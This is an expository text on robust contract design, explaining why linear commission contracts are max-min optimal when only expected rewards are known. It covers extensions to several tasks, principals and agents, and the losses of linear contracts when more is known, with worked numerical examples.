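When the payment for an intermediate reward lies above the line, nature gives *i*\* a distribution on that reward and one of the extremes, and gives every other action a distribution on the extremes alone. The other actions then pay the worker what they would under the affine contract, and *i*\* pays at least as much. The worker therefore still chooses *i*\*, and the employer keeps no more than under the affine contract. In the worked example, if the contract pays 2.5 for a reward of 5, nature makes the middling action yield only fives and tens. The worker then always earns 2.5 from it, and the employer keeps 3.5 instead of 4.5.

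When the payment lies below the line, nature does the reverse, putting *i*\*'s probability on the extreme rewards and that of the other actions on the reward in between and one extreme. The other actions then pay the worker no more than under the affine contract, and *i*\* pays the same. The worker again chooses *i*\* for the same expected payment, so the employer earns no more from *t* than from the affine contract. This is enough for the proof, though nature can often choose distributions that leave the employer with less. With the bonus of 2.5, these distributions would leave the employer 4.5, while the true worst case leaves 1.5.

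In each case, the affine contract does at least as well as *t* under some distributions with the known means. Its payoff is the same under all distributions with these means, so its guarantee is at least as high as *t*'s.

The employer can turn the affine contract into a linear one by dropping the constant, *t*(0). The constant raises the worker's pay by the same amount for every action, so dropping it does not change which action the worker chooses. Limited liability keeps *t*(0) from being negative, so dropping it can only save the employer money.

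### A shorter proof

The case analysis turns out to be unnecessary. Let every action yield only 0 or *X*, with action *i* yielding *X* with probability *R*ᵢ/*X*. The expected payment under any contract is then

$$T_i = \left(1 - \frac{R_i}{X}\right)t(0) + \frac{R_i}{X}\,t(X) = t(0) + \alpha R_i, \qquad \alpha = \frac{t(X) - t(0)}{X}$$

Payments for other rewards never come into play, so every contract behaves exactly like an affine one. If *α* is negative, paying nothing does at least as well, as before. Otherwise, the worker chooses the same action as under a plain share of *α*, and the employer pays *t*(0) more. Hence

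$$\text{guarantee of } t \;\le\; \text{payoff of } t \text{ here} \;\le\; \text{payoff of share } \alpha \text{ here} \;=\; \text{guarantee of share } \alpha$$

The last step holds because a linear contract gives the same expected payoff under all distributions with the known means. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) gives this argument for a worker who can combine several actions. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives it in a paragraph, and Zuo remarks that the 2019 proof was more complicated.

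The distributions in the longer proof also help to show that a nonlinear contract can do strictly worse. In the worked example, a contract that guarantees 4.5 must earn at least 4.5 in the all-or-nothing case, so it must pay 0 for a reward of 0 and 2.5 for a reward of 10. If it paid more than 1.25 for a reward of 5, nature could make the middling action more expensive. If it paid less, nature could make the worker prefer the free action. The share of 1/4 is therefore the only contract with this guarantee, so no other contract can weakly dominate it, as with Kos and Messner's lottery.

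### One worst case for every contract

The all-or-nothing distributions do not depend on the contract, whereas a worst case normally has to be chosen to suit a particular contract. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022) base their version of the proof, in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, on this fact. They use the same distributions for every contract, note that a linear contract is optimal whenever there are only two rewards, and conclude that no other contract can have a higher guarantee.

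It follows that the game against nature has a saddle point. Write *F*\* for the all-or-nothing distributions, *α*\* for the best share and *U* for the employer's expected payoff. For every contract *t* and all distributions *F* with the known means,

$$U(\alpha^*, F) \;=\; U(\alpha^*, F^*) \;\ge\; U(t, F^*)$$

The employer therefore gains nothing by drawing a contract at random. Against *F*\*, the employer earns at most *U*(*α*\*, *F*\*) from each contract that might be drawn, so the average is no higher. Hiding the draw until the work is done doesn't help either, because the worker would respond to the average payment for each reward, and those averages are themselves a contract.

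In pricing, by contrast, a lottery over prices could raise the guarantee because the worst distribution changed with the price. With mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the guarantee rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Randomising can also help in contracting when the employer is unsure which actions the worker can take. In Carroll's model, the employer knows only some of those actions, and *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) shows that the optimal contract is a randomised linear one.

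The employer can also use the saddle point to judge which further facts would be worth learning. A fact that holds under *F*\* cannot raise the guarantee. For instance, economists often assume that high rewards are relatively more likely under costlier actions, a condition called the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Dütting and colleagues point out that this always holds when there are only two possible rewards, as under *F*\*, and costlier actions have higher means. An employer who knows only the means and that this property holds should therefore still pay a plain share. The all-or-nothing rewards of *F*\* have the largest variance that the means allow, so an employer who knows that rewards vary less can rule out *F*\* and may be able to do better, as a later section explains.

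How plausible *F*\* is depends on the job. A lawyer working for a share of the damages, or a salesperson chasing one big order, brings in either everything or nothing. A shop assistant's monthly sales don't follow that pattern, so the employer may be able to rule out *F*\* and find a better contract, but the commission still earns the employer the guaranteed amount. With a fixed price, by contrast, an implausible worst case meant that the guarantee was far below what the seller would probably earn.

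### Commissions and price lotteries

Zuo places the theorem alongside the work on selling with known moments, which uses the same max-min criterion. The best price lottery and the best contract also protect the designer in the same way, by making the payoff depend only on the known moments. The intuition given in the 2019 talk is that someone who knows only the expected rewards may as well optimise with respect to them.

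| | Price lottery, known mean and cap | Linear contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer cannot see | The buyer's value | The worker's action |
| What the designer knows | One mean and a cap | A mean and a cost for each action |
| Designer's payoff | *a*(*v* − *L*) for values above *L*, otherwise zero | (1 − *α*)*x* for every reward |
| Worst distribution | Every price in a range earns the same | Only zero or the top reward |
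| Does randomising help? | Yes | No |

The lottery can earn more than its guarantee in some markets, but the commission's expected payoff is the same for every distribution with the known expected rewards. An employer who pays a commission therefore can't expect to earn either more or less than the guarantee.

These differences arise because an employer can observe the reward, but a seller cannot observe how much a buyer values the item. A seller would like to charge every buyer a fixed share of that value, since revenue would then depend only on its mean, but buyers would understate it. The random price instead makes the *expected* payment rise linearly with the value, without requiring buyers to report truthfully against their interest. An employer can take a share of the reward directly. Economists call the seller's problem *adverse selection* and the employer's *moral hazard*.

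This also explains why knowing the mean is enough for the employer but not for the seller. To make the expected payment rise with slope *a*, the seller needs a price density of *a*/*x*. If values have no cap, the total of this density is infinite however small *a* is, so no lottery can have it, and a seller who knows only the mean can guarantee nothing. A commission has no such limit, because the employer keeps the same share of every reward, even a rare and enormous one.

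The employer in the worked example would still be guaranteed 4.5 if the highest possible reward were 1,000 instead of 10. In the *Combinatorial Contracts* proof, nature chooses the list of rewards, and the proof uses only zero and the largest expected reward.

Rewards need a lower bound. If the work can lose money, a plain share would sometimes require the worker to pay the employer, which limited liability forbids. Suppose the worst possible result in the worked example is a loss of *D*. The best contract of the form *α*(*x* + *D*) that gets the worker to take the middling action still has a slope of 1/4, but the employer pays an extra *D*/4 on average for the same effort. The guarantee is 4.5 − *D*/4 as long as that is more than 2. Once *D* exceeds 10, the employer does best to pay nothing and accept the free action, even if such a loss is extremely unlikely.

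## Contracts with several tasks, agents or principals

The shorter proof in the previous section replaced each contract with a straight line through its payments at zero and at the top reward. That works when the employer observes a single number, but many jobs produce several results. A technician may repair machines and sell service plans, and the employer may see each week whether the repairs held and whether the technician met the sales target. Zuo proved that linear contracts, which here pay a separate rate for each task, remain max-min optimal in a version of this problem where the employer knows only the average results of each effort.

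### Why the end points are no longer enough

The employer sees one of four signals, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), where 1 means success at a task and 0 means failure. If each task succeeds half the time, the tasks may always succeed or fail together, or exactly one may succeed each time. A bonus for success at both tasks pays out half the time in the first case and never in the second. With a single reward that is either zero or its maximum, by contrast, the mean determines the distribution.

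Nature also cannot make every contract behave like an affine one. An affine contract for two tasks has only three numbers, a constant and two rates, so it cannot match every general contract, which sets four separate payments. If both tasks have a mean success rate of 100%, the signal must be (1, 1), and nature has no freedom there. The same holds at the other three corners. The end-point argument would still work if the possible signals formed a triangle, because an affine contract can match any three payments at its corners.

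### Zuo's proof with one task

Zuo measures effort by its average result, so the expected signal from effort *a* is *a* itself. The cost of effort, *c*(*a*), is smooth, increasing and strictly convex, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The set of possible efforts is compact (closed and bounded), and a worker who can choose some effort can also scale it down in proportion. The employer's benefit can be any function of effort. As before, payments cannot be negative and the worker knows the true distributions.

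The proof is easiest to follow with one task. Suppose the result is 0, 2 or 10, and the employer gains that amount. The worker can choose any average result *a* between 0 and 10, at a cost of *a*²/20. The contract pays the worker 0 for a result of 0, 2 for a result of 2, and 6 for a result of 10.

The first step is to find the *concave envelope* of the contract, *W*(*a*), the highest expected payment that effort *a* can earn under any distribution with mean *a*:

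$$W(a) = \max\Big\{\sum_k \lambda_k\, w(x_k) \;:\; \sum_k \lambda_k x_k = a,\;\; \sum_k \lambda_k = 1,\;\; \lambda_k \ge 0\Big\}$$

Here *w*(*x*ₖ) is the payment for result *x*ₖ, and *λ*ₖ is the probability of that result. On a graph of payments against results, the envelope is the upper of the two strings described in the previous section. In the example, it rises with slope 1 up to a result of 2 and with slope 1/2 from there to 10.

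Next, Zuo finds the effort that maximises *W*(*a*) − *c*(*a*). In the example, this is *a* = 5, where the marginal cost, *a*/10, equals the envelope's slope of 1/2. Zuo calls this effort *self-inducing* because the worker chooses it under an affine contract that touches the envelope there and never pays less than the original contract. This affine contract pays 1 + *x*/2 for a result of *x*. It matches the original payments for results of 2 and 10 and pays 1 more for a result of 0.

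Nature now chooses a distribution for effort 5 that uses only the points of contact. The result is 2 with probability 5/8 and 10 with probability 3/8, which gives the required mean of 5. The worker's expected pay for this effort is then 3.5 under either contract. Any other effort pays no more under the original contract than under the affine one, and 5 is already the worker's best choice under the affine contract. The worker therefore chooses 5 under both, and the employer keeps 1.5 on average. The affine contract earns the employer this same expected amount whatever the distribution, so the original contract cannot guarantee more.

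In the last step, Zuo replaces the affine contract with a linear one whose rate equals the marginal cost at the chosen effort, here 1/2. This produces the same effort for a lower payment.

| Contract | Pay for 0 | Pay for 2 | Pay for 10 | Expected pay at effort 5 | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 (nature's distribution) | 1.5 |
| Affine | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
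| Linear | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

### The same steps with two tasks

With two tasks, the string stretched over the payments becomes a sheet, and the supporting line becomes a plane. Suppose each success is worth 160 to the employer, and succeeding with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂ costs the technician 100(*a*₁² + *a*₂²). The contract pays a bonus of 160 when both tasks succeed and nothing otherwise.

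The bonus pays out most often when successes coincide as much as possible, so the envelope is 160 times the smaller of *a*₁ and *a*₂. The envelope minus cost is highest when both efforts are 0.4, where the marginal cost of each is 80. The supporting contract therefore pays 80 per success. It pays the same as the original at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so nature makes both tasks succeed 40% of the time and both fail otherwise. The employer keeps 64 under either contract.

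If the successes are independent instead, the bonus earns the technician 160*a*₁*a*₂ on average. That is less than the cost of any positive effort, so the technician makes no effort. Paying 80 per success still produces efforts of 0.4 and leaves the employer 64.

Zuo showed that if costs are quadratic and the employer's benefit is concave, the best linear contract pays the agent half of each task's marginal value to the employer. The rate is therefore higher for tasks with a higher marginal value.

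### Whether each step holds

In the main text, Zuo assumes only that the set of efforts is compact and that the worker can scale effort down, but describes self-inducing effort as the point where the envelope and the cost have the same slope. The slopes can differ there when the worker's highest effort is below the highest result. If the worker in the one-task example could not go above 4, the envelope would have a slope of 1/2 at 4, while the marginal cost would be 0.4. The supporting contract would still make the worker choose 4, so 4 would still meet the definition of self-inducing effort. In the appendix, Zuo avoids the problem by assuming that efforts cover every possible average of the signals.

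The proof also requires that some distribution reach the envelope's highest payment. This always holds if there are finitely many signals, or if the contract is continuous and the set of signals is compact.

One can skip the affine contract altogether. Let nature give every effort its highest expected payment, and let *a*\* be the effort the worker then chooses. The envelope is concave and never negative, so scaling effort down to *ρa*\* keeps at least a share *ρ* of the pay. The worker prefers *a*\*, so the pay lost must be at least the cost saved:

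$$(1-\rho)\,W(a^*) \;\ge\; W(a^*) - W(\rho a^*) \;\ge\; c(a^*) - c(\rho a^*)$$

Dividing by 1 − *ρ* and letting *ρ* approach 1 gives

$$W(a^*) \;\ge\; \sum_i a_i^*\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial a_i}(a^*)$$

The right-hand side is the expected pay under a linear contract whose rates are the marginal costs at *a*\*. Because costs are convex, that contract makes the worker choose *a*\*. Under every distribution, it therefore earns the employer at least as much as the original contract does here. This argument holds even if the available efforts do not cover every possible average.

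Unlike the theorem for a single reward, this result requires that the worker be able to scale effort down. Suppose the technician must do each task fully or not at all, and a task done fully always succeeds. Doing one task costs 100 and doing both costs 300. A bonus of 300 for succeeding at both gets both done. A linear contract has to pay at least 200 per task, or 400 in total, because adding the second task costs 200. The bonus is therefore better, even in the worst case.

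*Optimal Robust Contract Design* considers several observable outcomes when the employer does not know all the actions available to the worker. Given a convex lower bound on the cost of each action, the best contract without randomisation is again linear in the outcomes.

### One worker who can combine actions

A worker may also be able to take any set of separate actions, such as calling old customers and visiting new ones. In *Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues assume that the employer observes one reward and knows the cost of each action and the expected reward of every set. The reward distributions are otherwise unknown, including which rewards are possible. The shorter proof in the previous section, with sets in place of actions, shows that the best linear contract is max-min optimal. "Worst case" has the same meaning as before because a single worker picks the set that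 is best for them.

The best share is hard to compute because 30 actions already form more than a billion sets. In an example adapted from Dütting and colleagues, two actions cost 10 each, and each brings in 30 on its own, but together they bring in 50. A third action costs 30 and brings in 60, whether or not the worker also takes the others.

| Lowest share | Actions taken | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
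| 1/3 | One of the cheap ones | 20 |
| 1/2 | Both cheap ones | 25 |
| 1 | The expensive one | 0 |

The best share is 1/2. At a share of 1, one action replaces two. Dütting and colleagues showed that such replacements do not happen when expected rewards satisfy a condition called *gross substitutes*. Apart from special ties, each change in the chosen actions then either adds one action or replaces one with a more expensive one. With *n* actions, the number of changes grows no faster than *n*², so a computer can find the best share quickly. Under the weaker condition that actions have diminishing returns, finding the best share is NP-hard.

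### Several principals who share a worker

The technician might work for two clients instead of one employer, which economists call *common agency*. Zuo takes the form of limited liability from *Robust contracts in common agency* (Marku, Ocampo and Tondji, 2024), which studies principals that know only some of the agent's actions. Under this form, the principals' total payment to the agent can never be negative, but a single principal may charge the agent for some results.

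Zuo proved that, for any set of contracts the principals use, some set of affine contracts gives every principal at least as high a guarantee. The agent cares only about total pay, so the proof applies the earlier steps to the sum of the contracts and then divides the supporting affine contract among the principals. Each principal's part has to match their original contract at the points of contact.

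The proof as written has a gap when there are few points of contact. Many affine contracts then match the original payments at those points, and the ones chosen may not add up to the supporting contract, so the agent might choose a different effort. An easy repair is to choose such contracts for all principals but one and give the last principal the remainder of the supporting contract, which also matches the original payments at those points.

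The theorem compares whole sets of contracts and does not imply that principals who choose separately will arrive at a good one. With smooth, concave benefits and costs such as the technician's, Zuo found an equilibrium in linear contracts. Suppose one client gains 160 from a successful repair and the other gains 160 from a successful sale. In equilibrium, each client pays the technician about 107 for success at their own task and charges about 53 for success at the other, which takes back part of what the other client pays.

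The technician receives a net 53 per success and chooses efforts of about 0.27, compared with 0.4 when one employer values both tasks. The clients together keep 57 instead of 64. More principals make this worse, because with quadratic costs and *n* principals, the total rate for a task is their combined marginal value divided by *n* + 1.

### Hiring a team

In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues consider a principal who hires several agents, each of whom chooses whether to work. The principal observes only the team's reward. The principal knows each agent's cost of working, the list of possible rewards and the expected reward for every set of agents who might work, but not the reward distributions. A linear contract promises each agent a fixed share of the reward.

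To get a set *S* of agents to work, the principal must pay agent *i* a share of at least

$$\alpha_i = \frac{c_i}{f(S) - f(S \setminus \{i\})}$$

where *f*(*S*) is the expected reward when *S* works and the denominator is what agent *i* adds to it. Suppose one agent working alone brings in 50 on average, two bring in 75, and working costs each of them 25. A principal who hires one agent pays half the reward and keeps 25. With two, each adds only 25 and so needs the entire reward, which is impossible to pay without a loss. The principal should hire one.

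An agent's best choice may depend on what the others do, so a contract can have several equilibria, or none without randomising. In a *pure Nash equilibrium*, no agent who works would gain by stopping, and no agent who does not work would gain by starting. Dütting and colleagues define the guarantee of a contract *t* as

$$\min_{q}\;\max_{S \in \mathrm{NE}(q,t)}\; u_P(S, q, t)$$

Nature picks the distributions *q* that are worst for the principal, and the agents then play the pure equilibrium in NE(*q*, *t*) that gives the principal the highest payoff, *u*_P. A linear contract has the highest guaranteed payoff, by the proof with all-or-nothing distributions in the previous section.

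Assuming that agents play the equilibrium that is best for the principal can matter a great deal. Suppose two agents bring in 90 on average if both work and nothing otherwise, at a cost of 20 each. Giving each agent a 2/9 share makes it worthwhile to work if the other does, and leaves the principal 50 on average. But nobody working is also an equilibrium, because an agent who works alone produces nothing. The principal then gets nothing, and no other contract can remove this equilibrium.

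Linear contracts still do at least as well as any others under the pessimistic rule, provided that work always has a positive cost. Under the all-or-nothing distributions, any contract gives each agent the same incentives as some share of the reward, unless the agent's pay falls with the reward. Such an agent never works, and would not work with a share of zero either. The linear contract with these shares therefore has the same equilibria as the original contract and pays the agents no more in any of them. Its equilibria do not depend on the distribution, so its guarantee is at least as high as the original's.

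*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) shows when a principal can avoid relying on a favourable equilibrium. It defines equilibrium broadly, allowing agents to randomise and coordinate. Like Zhang's condition on bidders, the definition requires only that no agent would earn more on average by always making one fixed choice. If each agent adds less when more of the others work, an algorithm can find shares that earn the principal, in every such equilibrium, at least a constant fraction of the most that any linear contract could earn in any equilibrium. The method includes scaling up the shares of a contract that has one good equilibrium. For a wider class of rewards, known as XOS, this guarantee is not always possible, even for pure equilibria.

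### When the agents do not know the distribution either

The agents discussed so far know the true distributions, but Zuo also considers a team whose members know only the average output from each combination of efforts. In this team, output is zero if any agent does nothing, and even full effort yields less on average than the highest possible output. If at least one agent's contract is not affine, the only *ex-post robust equilibrium* is for nobody to work.

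An ex-post robust equilibrium is a set of efforts that is a Nash equilibrium under every distribution with the known means. A contract that is not affine leaves a gap between the highest and lowest expected pay at any positive output below the maximum. Nature can use the gap to make an agent's expected pay the same after a small cut in effort. The agent then prefers the cut, so the original efforts are not an equilibrium under that distribution. (To rule out random efforts, Zuo also treats the highest expected pay as concave in each agent's effort, which does not follow from the stated assumptions.)

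Zuo explains the result by saying that agents who dislike ambiguity stop working, but the definition requires much more than caution. A cautious agent would judge each effort by its lowest expected pay. In the earlier example, the single worker's contract pays 0, 2 and 6 for results of 0, 2 and 10, so the lowest expected pay for effort *a* is 0.6*a*. A cautious worker therefore chooses an effort of 6, more than the 5 that the worker chose under nature's distribution.

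The theorem shows that only affine contracts can support positive efforts that no agent would want to change after learning the distribution. It does not imply that teams on nonlinear contracts will stop working, since zero effort is an equilibrium under linear contracts too. In both cases, it is an equilibrium only because every agent is essential, so nobody gains by working alone.

### When actions are unknown

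Other work on groups assumes that the principal does not know everything the agents can do. Dai and Toikka (2022) found in *Robust Incentives for Teams* that a principal who wants a guarantee should align the agents' interests, so that they all gain or lose together. If payments must exactly divide the team's output, each agent receives a fixed share. The agents still have a reason to let others do the work.

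The argument requires that agents can affect one another's results. *Robust Performance Evaluation* (2024) studies a principal who knows that the agents are identical and work independently. Among contracts that treat agents alike, every worst-case optimal one is then nonlinear and makes each agent's pay depend on another's performance.

Linear contracts can also fail to be optimal in hierarchies. In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) consider a principal who pays a supervisor, who in turn pays a worker. Linear contracts are optimal for the principal if the supervisor knows all of the worker's actions, or if the supervisor may know more actions than the principal but maximises a guaranteed payoff because the worker may have still others. They may not be optimal if the supervisor knows exactly as much as the principal.

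Walton and Carroll trace the difference to two conditions. First, if some distribution of output is a possible response to a contract, so is any other with the same mean and higher expected pay. Second, a response that is not possible under a contract remains so if the contract is changed to pay less for it and more for every possible response. The hierarchy in which linear contracts can fail violates the second condition. Both conditions hold for a single worker when the employer knows nothing about the reward distributions except their means. An action's distribution could always be another one with the same mean and higher expected pay, and the worker chooses by comparing expected pay with cost.

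## What a linear contract gives up when more is known

A share gives the best guarantee to an employer who knows only costs and expected rewards, but one who also knows the reward distributions can often earn more with another contract. The website owner, for instance, kept 5.06 with the best contract and 3.87 with the best share. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, works out how large this loss can become.

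In the simplest example, the worker can choose a free action that always yields a reward of 1 or an action that costs the worker 4/3 and always yields 3. An employer who pays 4/3 for a reward of 3 and nothing for a reward of 1 keeps 5/3. Under a linear contract, the worker's share of the reward must be at least 2/3 for the worker to choose the costlier action. The employer then pays 2 and keeps 1, the same amount as if it paid nothing.

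The share is expensive here because it also rewards the worker for the 1 that the free action produces anyway. Paying two-thirds of everything above 1 would do as well as the best contract. A share can also do worse than the best contract when the lowest reward is zero, where that correction is unavailable. In an example from the 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues, the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 7, and three actions with costs of 0, 1 and 2 yield average rewards of 0, 4 and 6. Paying a bonus of 3 when the reward is 7 leaves the employer 3.5 on average, while the best share leaves 3.

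The table gives the largest possible ratio between the payoff from the best contract and the payoff from the best share.

| What is limited | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of actions, *n* | *n* |
| Expected rewards, between 1 and *H* | Proportional to log *H* |
| Costs, between 1 and *C* | Proportional to log *C* |
| Number of possible rewards, if three or more | No limit |

A large loss therefore requires many actions, a wide range of expected rewards and a wide range of costs, all at once.

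### The upper envelope

The bounds follow from a graph of the worker's expected gain against the worker's share *α*, which runs from 0 to 1. Action *i* is the line *αR*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ, which starts at −*c*ᵢ and has slope *R*ᵢ. The worker always picks the action whose line is highest. The path along the top of the lines, called the *upper envelope*, bends upwards at each share where the worker switches actions. From left to right, each new action has a higher expected reward *R*ᵢ, cost *c*ᵢ and surplus *R*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ.

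Under a linear contract, some actions may never be the worker's best choice. If three actions yield 1, 3 and 6 at costs of 0, 1 and 2, the worker switches directly from the first to the third when the share reaches 40%, and no share makes the worker choose the second.

The picture also shows the employer's payoff. At share *α*, the employer keeps (1 − *α*)*R*ᵢ, which is how much further the worker's current line would rise if extended to the right-hand edge.

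Now suppose *N* actions appear on the envelope, and the worker starts choosing action *i* at share *α*ᵢ. The envelope starts at height 0, because one action is free. At *α* = 1 the worker receives the whole reward and chooses the action with the largest surplus, *W*, so the envelope ends at height *W*. Its total climb is the sum of each segment's width times its slope. With *α*₁ = 0 and *α*_{N+1} = 1,

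$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)\,R_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-\alpha_i)\,R_i \;\le\; N \times \text{(payoff from the best share)}$$

The last step holds because (1 − *α*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ is what the employer keeps at share *α*ᵢ. No contract can leave the employer more than *W*, because the worker's pay must cover the cost of the action. The best contract therefore earns the employer at most *N* times what the best share does, and *N* is at most *n*. Dütting and colleagues reach the same bound by adding up the increases in surplus from one action to the next.

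The climb also gives the bound for expected rewards. Write *L* for the payoff from the best share. At any share *α*, the slope of the envelope is at most *L*/(1 − *α*), because otherwise the employer would keep more than *L* there. It is also at most *H*, the largest expected reward. Adding up the climb under these two limits gives

$$W \;\le\; L\left(1 + \ln\frac{H}{L}\right)$$

This has the same form as the equation for the best price lottery with a known mean and a cap. If every action yields at least 1 on average, *L* is at least 1, and the ratio is at most 1 + ln *H*. For *H* = 1,000, this bound is 7.9. Dütting and colleagues instead group the actions so that expected rewards at most double within a group. Their bound is twice the number of groups, which is 20 for the same *H*. They use a similar grouping for costs.

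### Markets where a share does badly

To show that the factor *n* cannot be improved, Dütting and colleagues constructed markets in which every useful share leaves the employer exactly 1. For a small number *ε*, action *i* always yields *R*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ, where

$$R_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,i-1}}, \qquad c_i = R_i - i + \varepsilon(i-1)$$

With four actions and *ε* = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

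| Action | Reward | Cost | Surplus | Lowest share | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 1 |

An informed employer pays 996.3 for a reward of 1,000, pays nothing for any other reward, and keeps 3.7. As *ε* shrinks, this figure approaches 4. With many actions and *ε* close to 1, the ratio in these markets approaches 1 + ln *H*, so this bound cannot be improved either.

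In these unusual markets, the employer can infer the action from the reward, so there is hardly a hidden-action problem. The surplus from the fourth action is less than 0.4% of its reward, so if its cost had been underestimated by half a per cent, the action would actually lose money. In the two examples where the free action's average reward is zero or more, the website owner's and the one with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, the best contract earns only 31% and 17% more than the best share, respectively.

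The loss from using a linear contract can be unlimited even with only three possible rewards. Suppose the first three of the same four actions yield either 0 or 1,000, with the same means as before, and the fourth yields 1,001 with probability one in a thousand and 1,000 otherwise. The employer can then pay 996,300 for a reward of 1,001 and nothing otherwise. Only the fourth action can earn this payment, its expected value equals the action's cost, and the employer again keeps 3.7. The best linear contract still leaves the employer about 1. Adding more actions can make the ratio between these two profits arbitrarily large without adding any rewards. But if the true chance of a 1,001 reward were 0.9 in a thousand, the expected payment would no longer cover the cost, and the worker would take the free action.

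Large losses can remain even when the contract need not be linear. Dütting and colleagues constructed other markets in which the best contract whose payments never fall as the reward rises earns only about 1/(*n* − 1) of what the best unrestricted contract earns. The unrestricted contract pays only for the second-highest reward. All of these examples satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, so that common assumption does not prevent large losses.

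### Workers whose costs vary

The examples in which linear contracts do badly assume the employer knows exactly what each action costs the worker. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022) found in *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* that a linear contract can do much better when workers differ in ability and the employer knows only the distribution of their abilities.

Suppose action *i* takes *γ*ᵢ units of effort, and each unit costs the worker *c*. A worker with a unit cost of *c*/2 who receives half the reward compares the actions by

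$$\tfrac{1}{2}R_i - \tfrac{c}{2}\gamma_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_i - c\,\gamma_i\right)$$

This worker therefore chooses the action that would create the largest surplus for a worker with unit cost *c*. The employer keeps half the reward, which is at least half of that surplus.

One can now match each worker with another whose unit cost is half as high. If unit costs start at zero and higher ones are never more common than lower ones, as with a uniform distribution, there are at least half as many matched workers as original ones. The employer's expected payoff is then at least half of one half, or a quarter, of the largest possible expected surplus. This holds for any number of actions, and the employer needs no details of the reward distributions.

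The argument fails for workers near the bottom of the range if the lowest unit cost is above zero, because no worker has half their cost. Alon and colleagues therefore require that these workers do not create nearly all of the surplus. For instance, if workers with at most three times the lowest unit cost create at most a third of the surplus, and higher costs are again never more common than lower ones, some share earns at least a ninth of the total surplus.

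A wide range of abilities does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, unit costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100, and an expected reward of *i* takes effort proportional to *i*^λ. When *λ* is 1.01, workers with unit costs below 2 create 99.8% of the surplus, and the best share earns at most 0.4% of it. When *λ* is at least 3, the best share earns at least 18.5%. Alon and colleagues caution against taking the exact fractions too literally. The more useful finding is that with enough variation in ability, the loss no longer grows with the number of actions. Under debt contracts, which pay the worker only what exceeds a fixed sum, the loss can still grow with the number of actions despite that variation.

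### When the variances are known too

An employer with past sales data may know the variance of the reward from each action as well as its mean. The proof that paying a share of the reward is max-min optimal then fails if any variance is below *R*(*X* − *R*), where *R* is the action's mean reward and *X* the top reward, because the all-or-nothing distributions used in the proof have a larger variance than the known one.

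More contracts also become safe. If the payment is *a* + *bx* + *dx*², its average for an action with mean *R* and variance *σ*² is

$$a + bR + d\,(R^2 + \sigma^2)$$

The employer knows all of these numbers, so a quadratic contract now gives the same protection as a share.

Suppose rewards can be anything from 0 to 10, and the worker has two actions. Action A has mean 5, variance 1 and a cost of 0.5. Action B has mean 4, variance 16 and no cost. A linear contract must give the worker half the reward to make them choose A, which leaves the employer 2.5 on average. The best linear contract therefore pays the worker nothing, and the employer keeps the average reward of 4 from action B.

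Now let the employer pay *x*(10 − *x*)/32 for a reward of *x*.

| Action | Average of *x* | Average of *x*² | Expected payment | Payment less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 26 | (50 − 26)/32 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 32 | (40 − 32)/32 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The worker is indifferent and takes A because the employer prefers it. The employer keeps 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 under every distribution that fits. Dividing by 31 instead of 32 makes the worker strictly prefer A and still leaves the employer 4.23. Linear contracts are therefore no longer max-min optimal.

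No other contract guarantees more than 4.25. Suppose the only possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities of 2%, 96% and 2% under A and 44%, 32% and 24% under B. These probabilities match the known means and variances. Only a reward of 5 is more likely under A, so the cheapest way to make the worker choose A is to pay for that reward alone. Each unit paid for it raises the worker's expected pay by 0.96 − 0.32 = 0.64 more under A than under B. The employer must therefore pay 0.5/0.64, or 0.78, for a reward of 5, which costs 0.75 on average and leaves 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. The quadratic contract pays exactly this amount for a reward of 5 and nothing for 0 or 10.

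### What the quadratic contract relies on

This contract penalises spread in the reward, so it pays less for a reward of 8 than for one of 5, and a worker who can discard output will do so. Suppose A yields 4 or 6 with equal probability and B yields 0 or 8. A worker who cuts every reward above 5 down to 5 gains 0.39 from B and 0.27 from A, after costs. The worker therefore chooses B, and the employer keeps 2.11.

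Requiring that payments never fall as the reward rises removes the problem, but in this example it also removes the gain. Under the same two distributions, the worker chooses A only if the total of the payments for 4 and 6 exceeds the total for 0 and 8 by at least 1. Since the payment for 8 is at least the payment for 6, the payment for 4 must be at least 1, and so must the payment for 6. The employer therefore pays at least 1 on average for action A and keeps at most 4, which it can also get by paying nothing.

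The employer also needs to know that B is risky. If the employer knows only that the variances are at most 1 and 16, A could always yield 5, while B yields 5 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. The worker then prefers B under the quadratic contract, and the employer keeps 3.38. Paying nothing, which guarantees 4, is again the best choice. In pricing, by contrast, an upper limit on the variance was as good as its exact value.

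More generally, the best linear contract stays max-min optimal under upper limits on the variances, as long as the limits allow every action to yield only zero or the largest expected reward. Every contract then behaves like an affine one, as it did with zero and the top reward. For the salesperson who brings in 10,000 or 30,000 on average, hard work could always bring in 30,000. Coasting could bring in 30,000 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of about 14,100. If the limit on the standard deviation is above this figure, the best commission is still max-min optimal.

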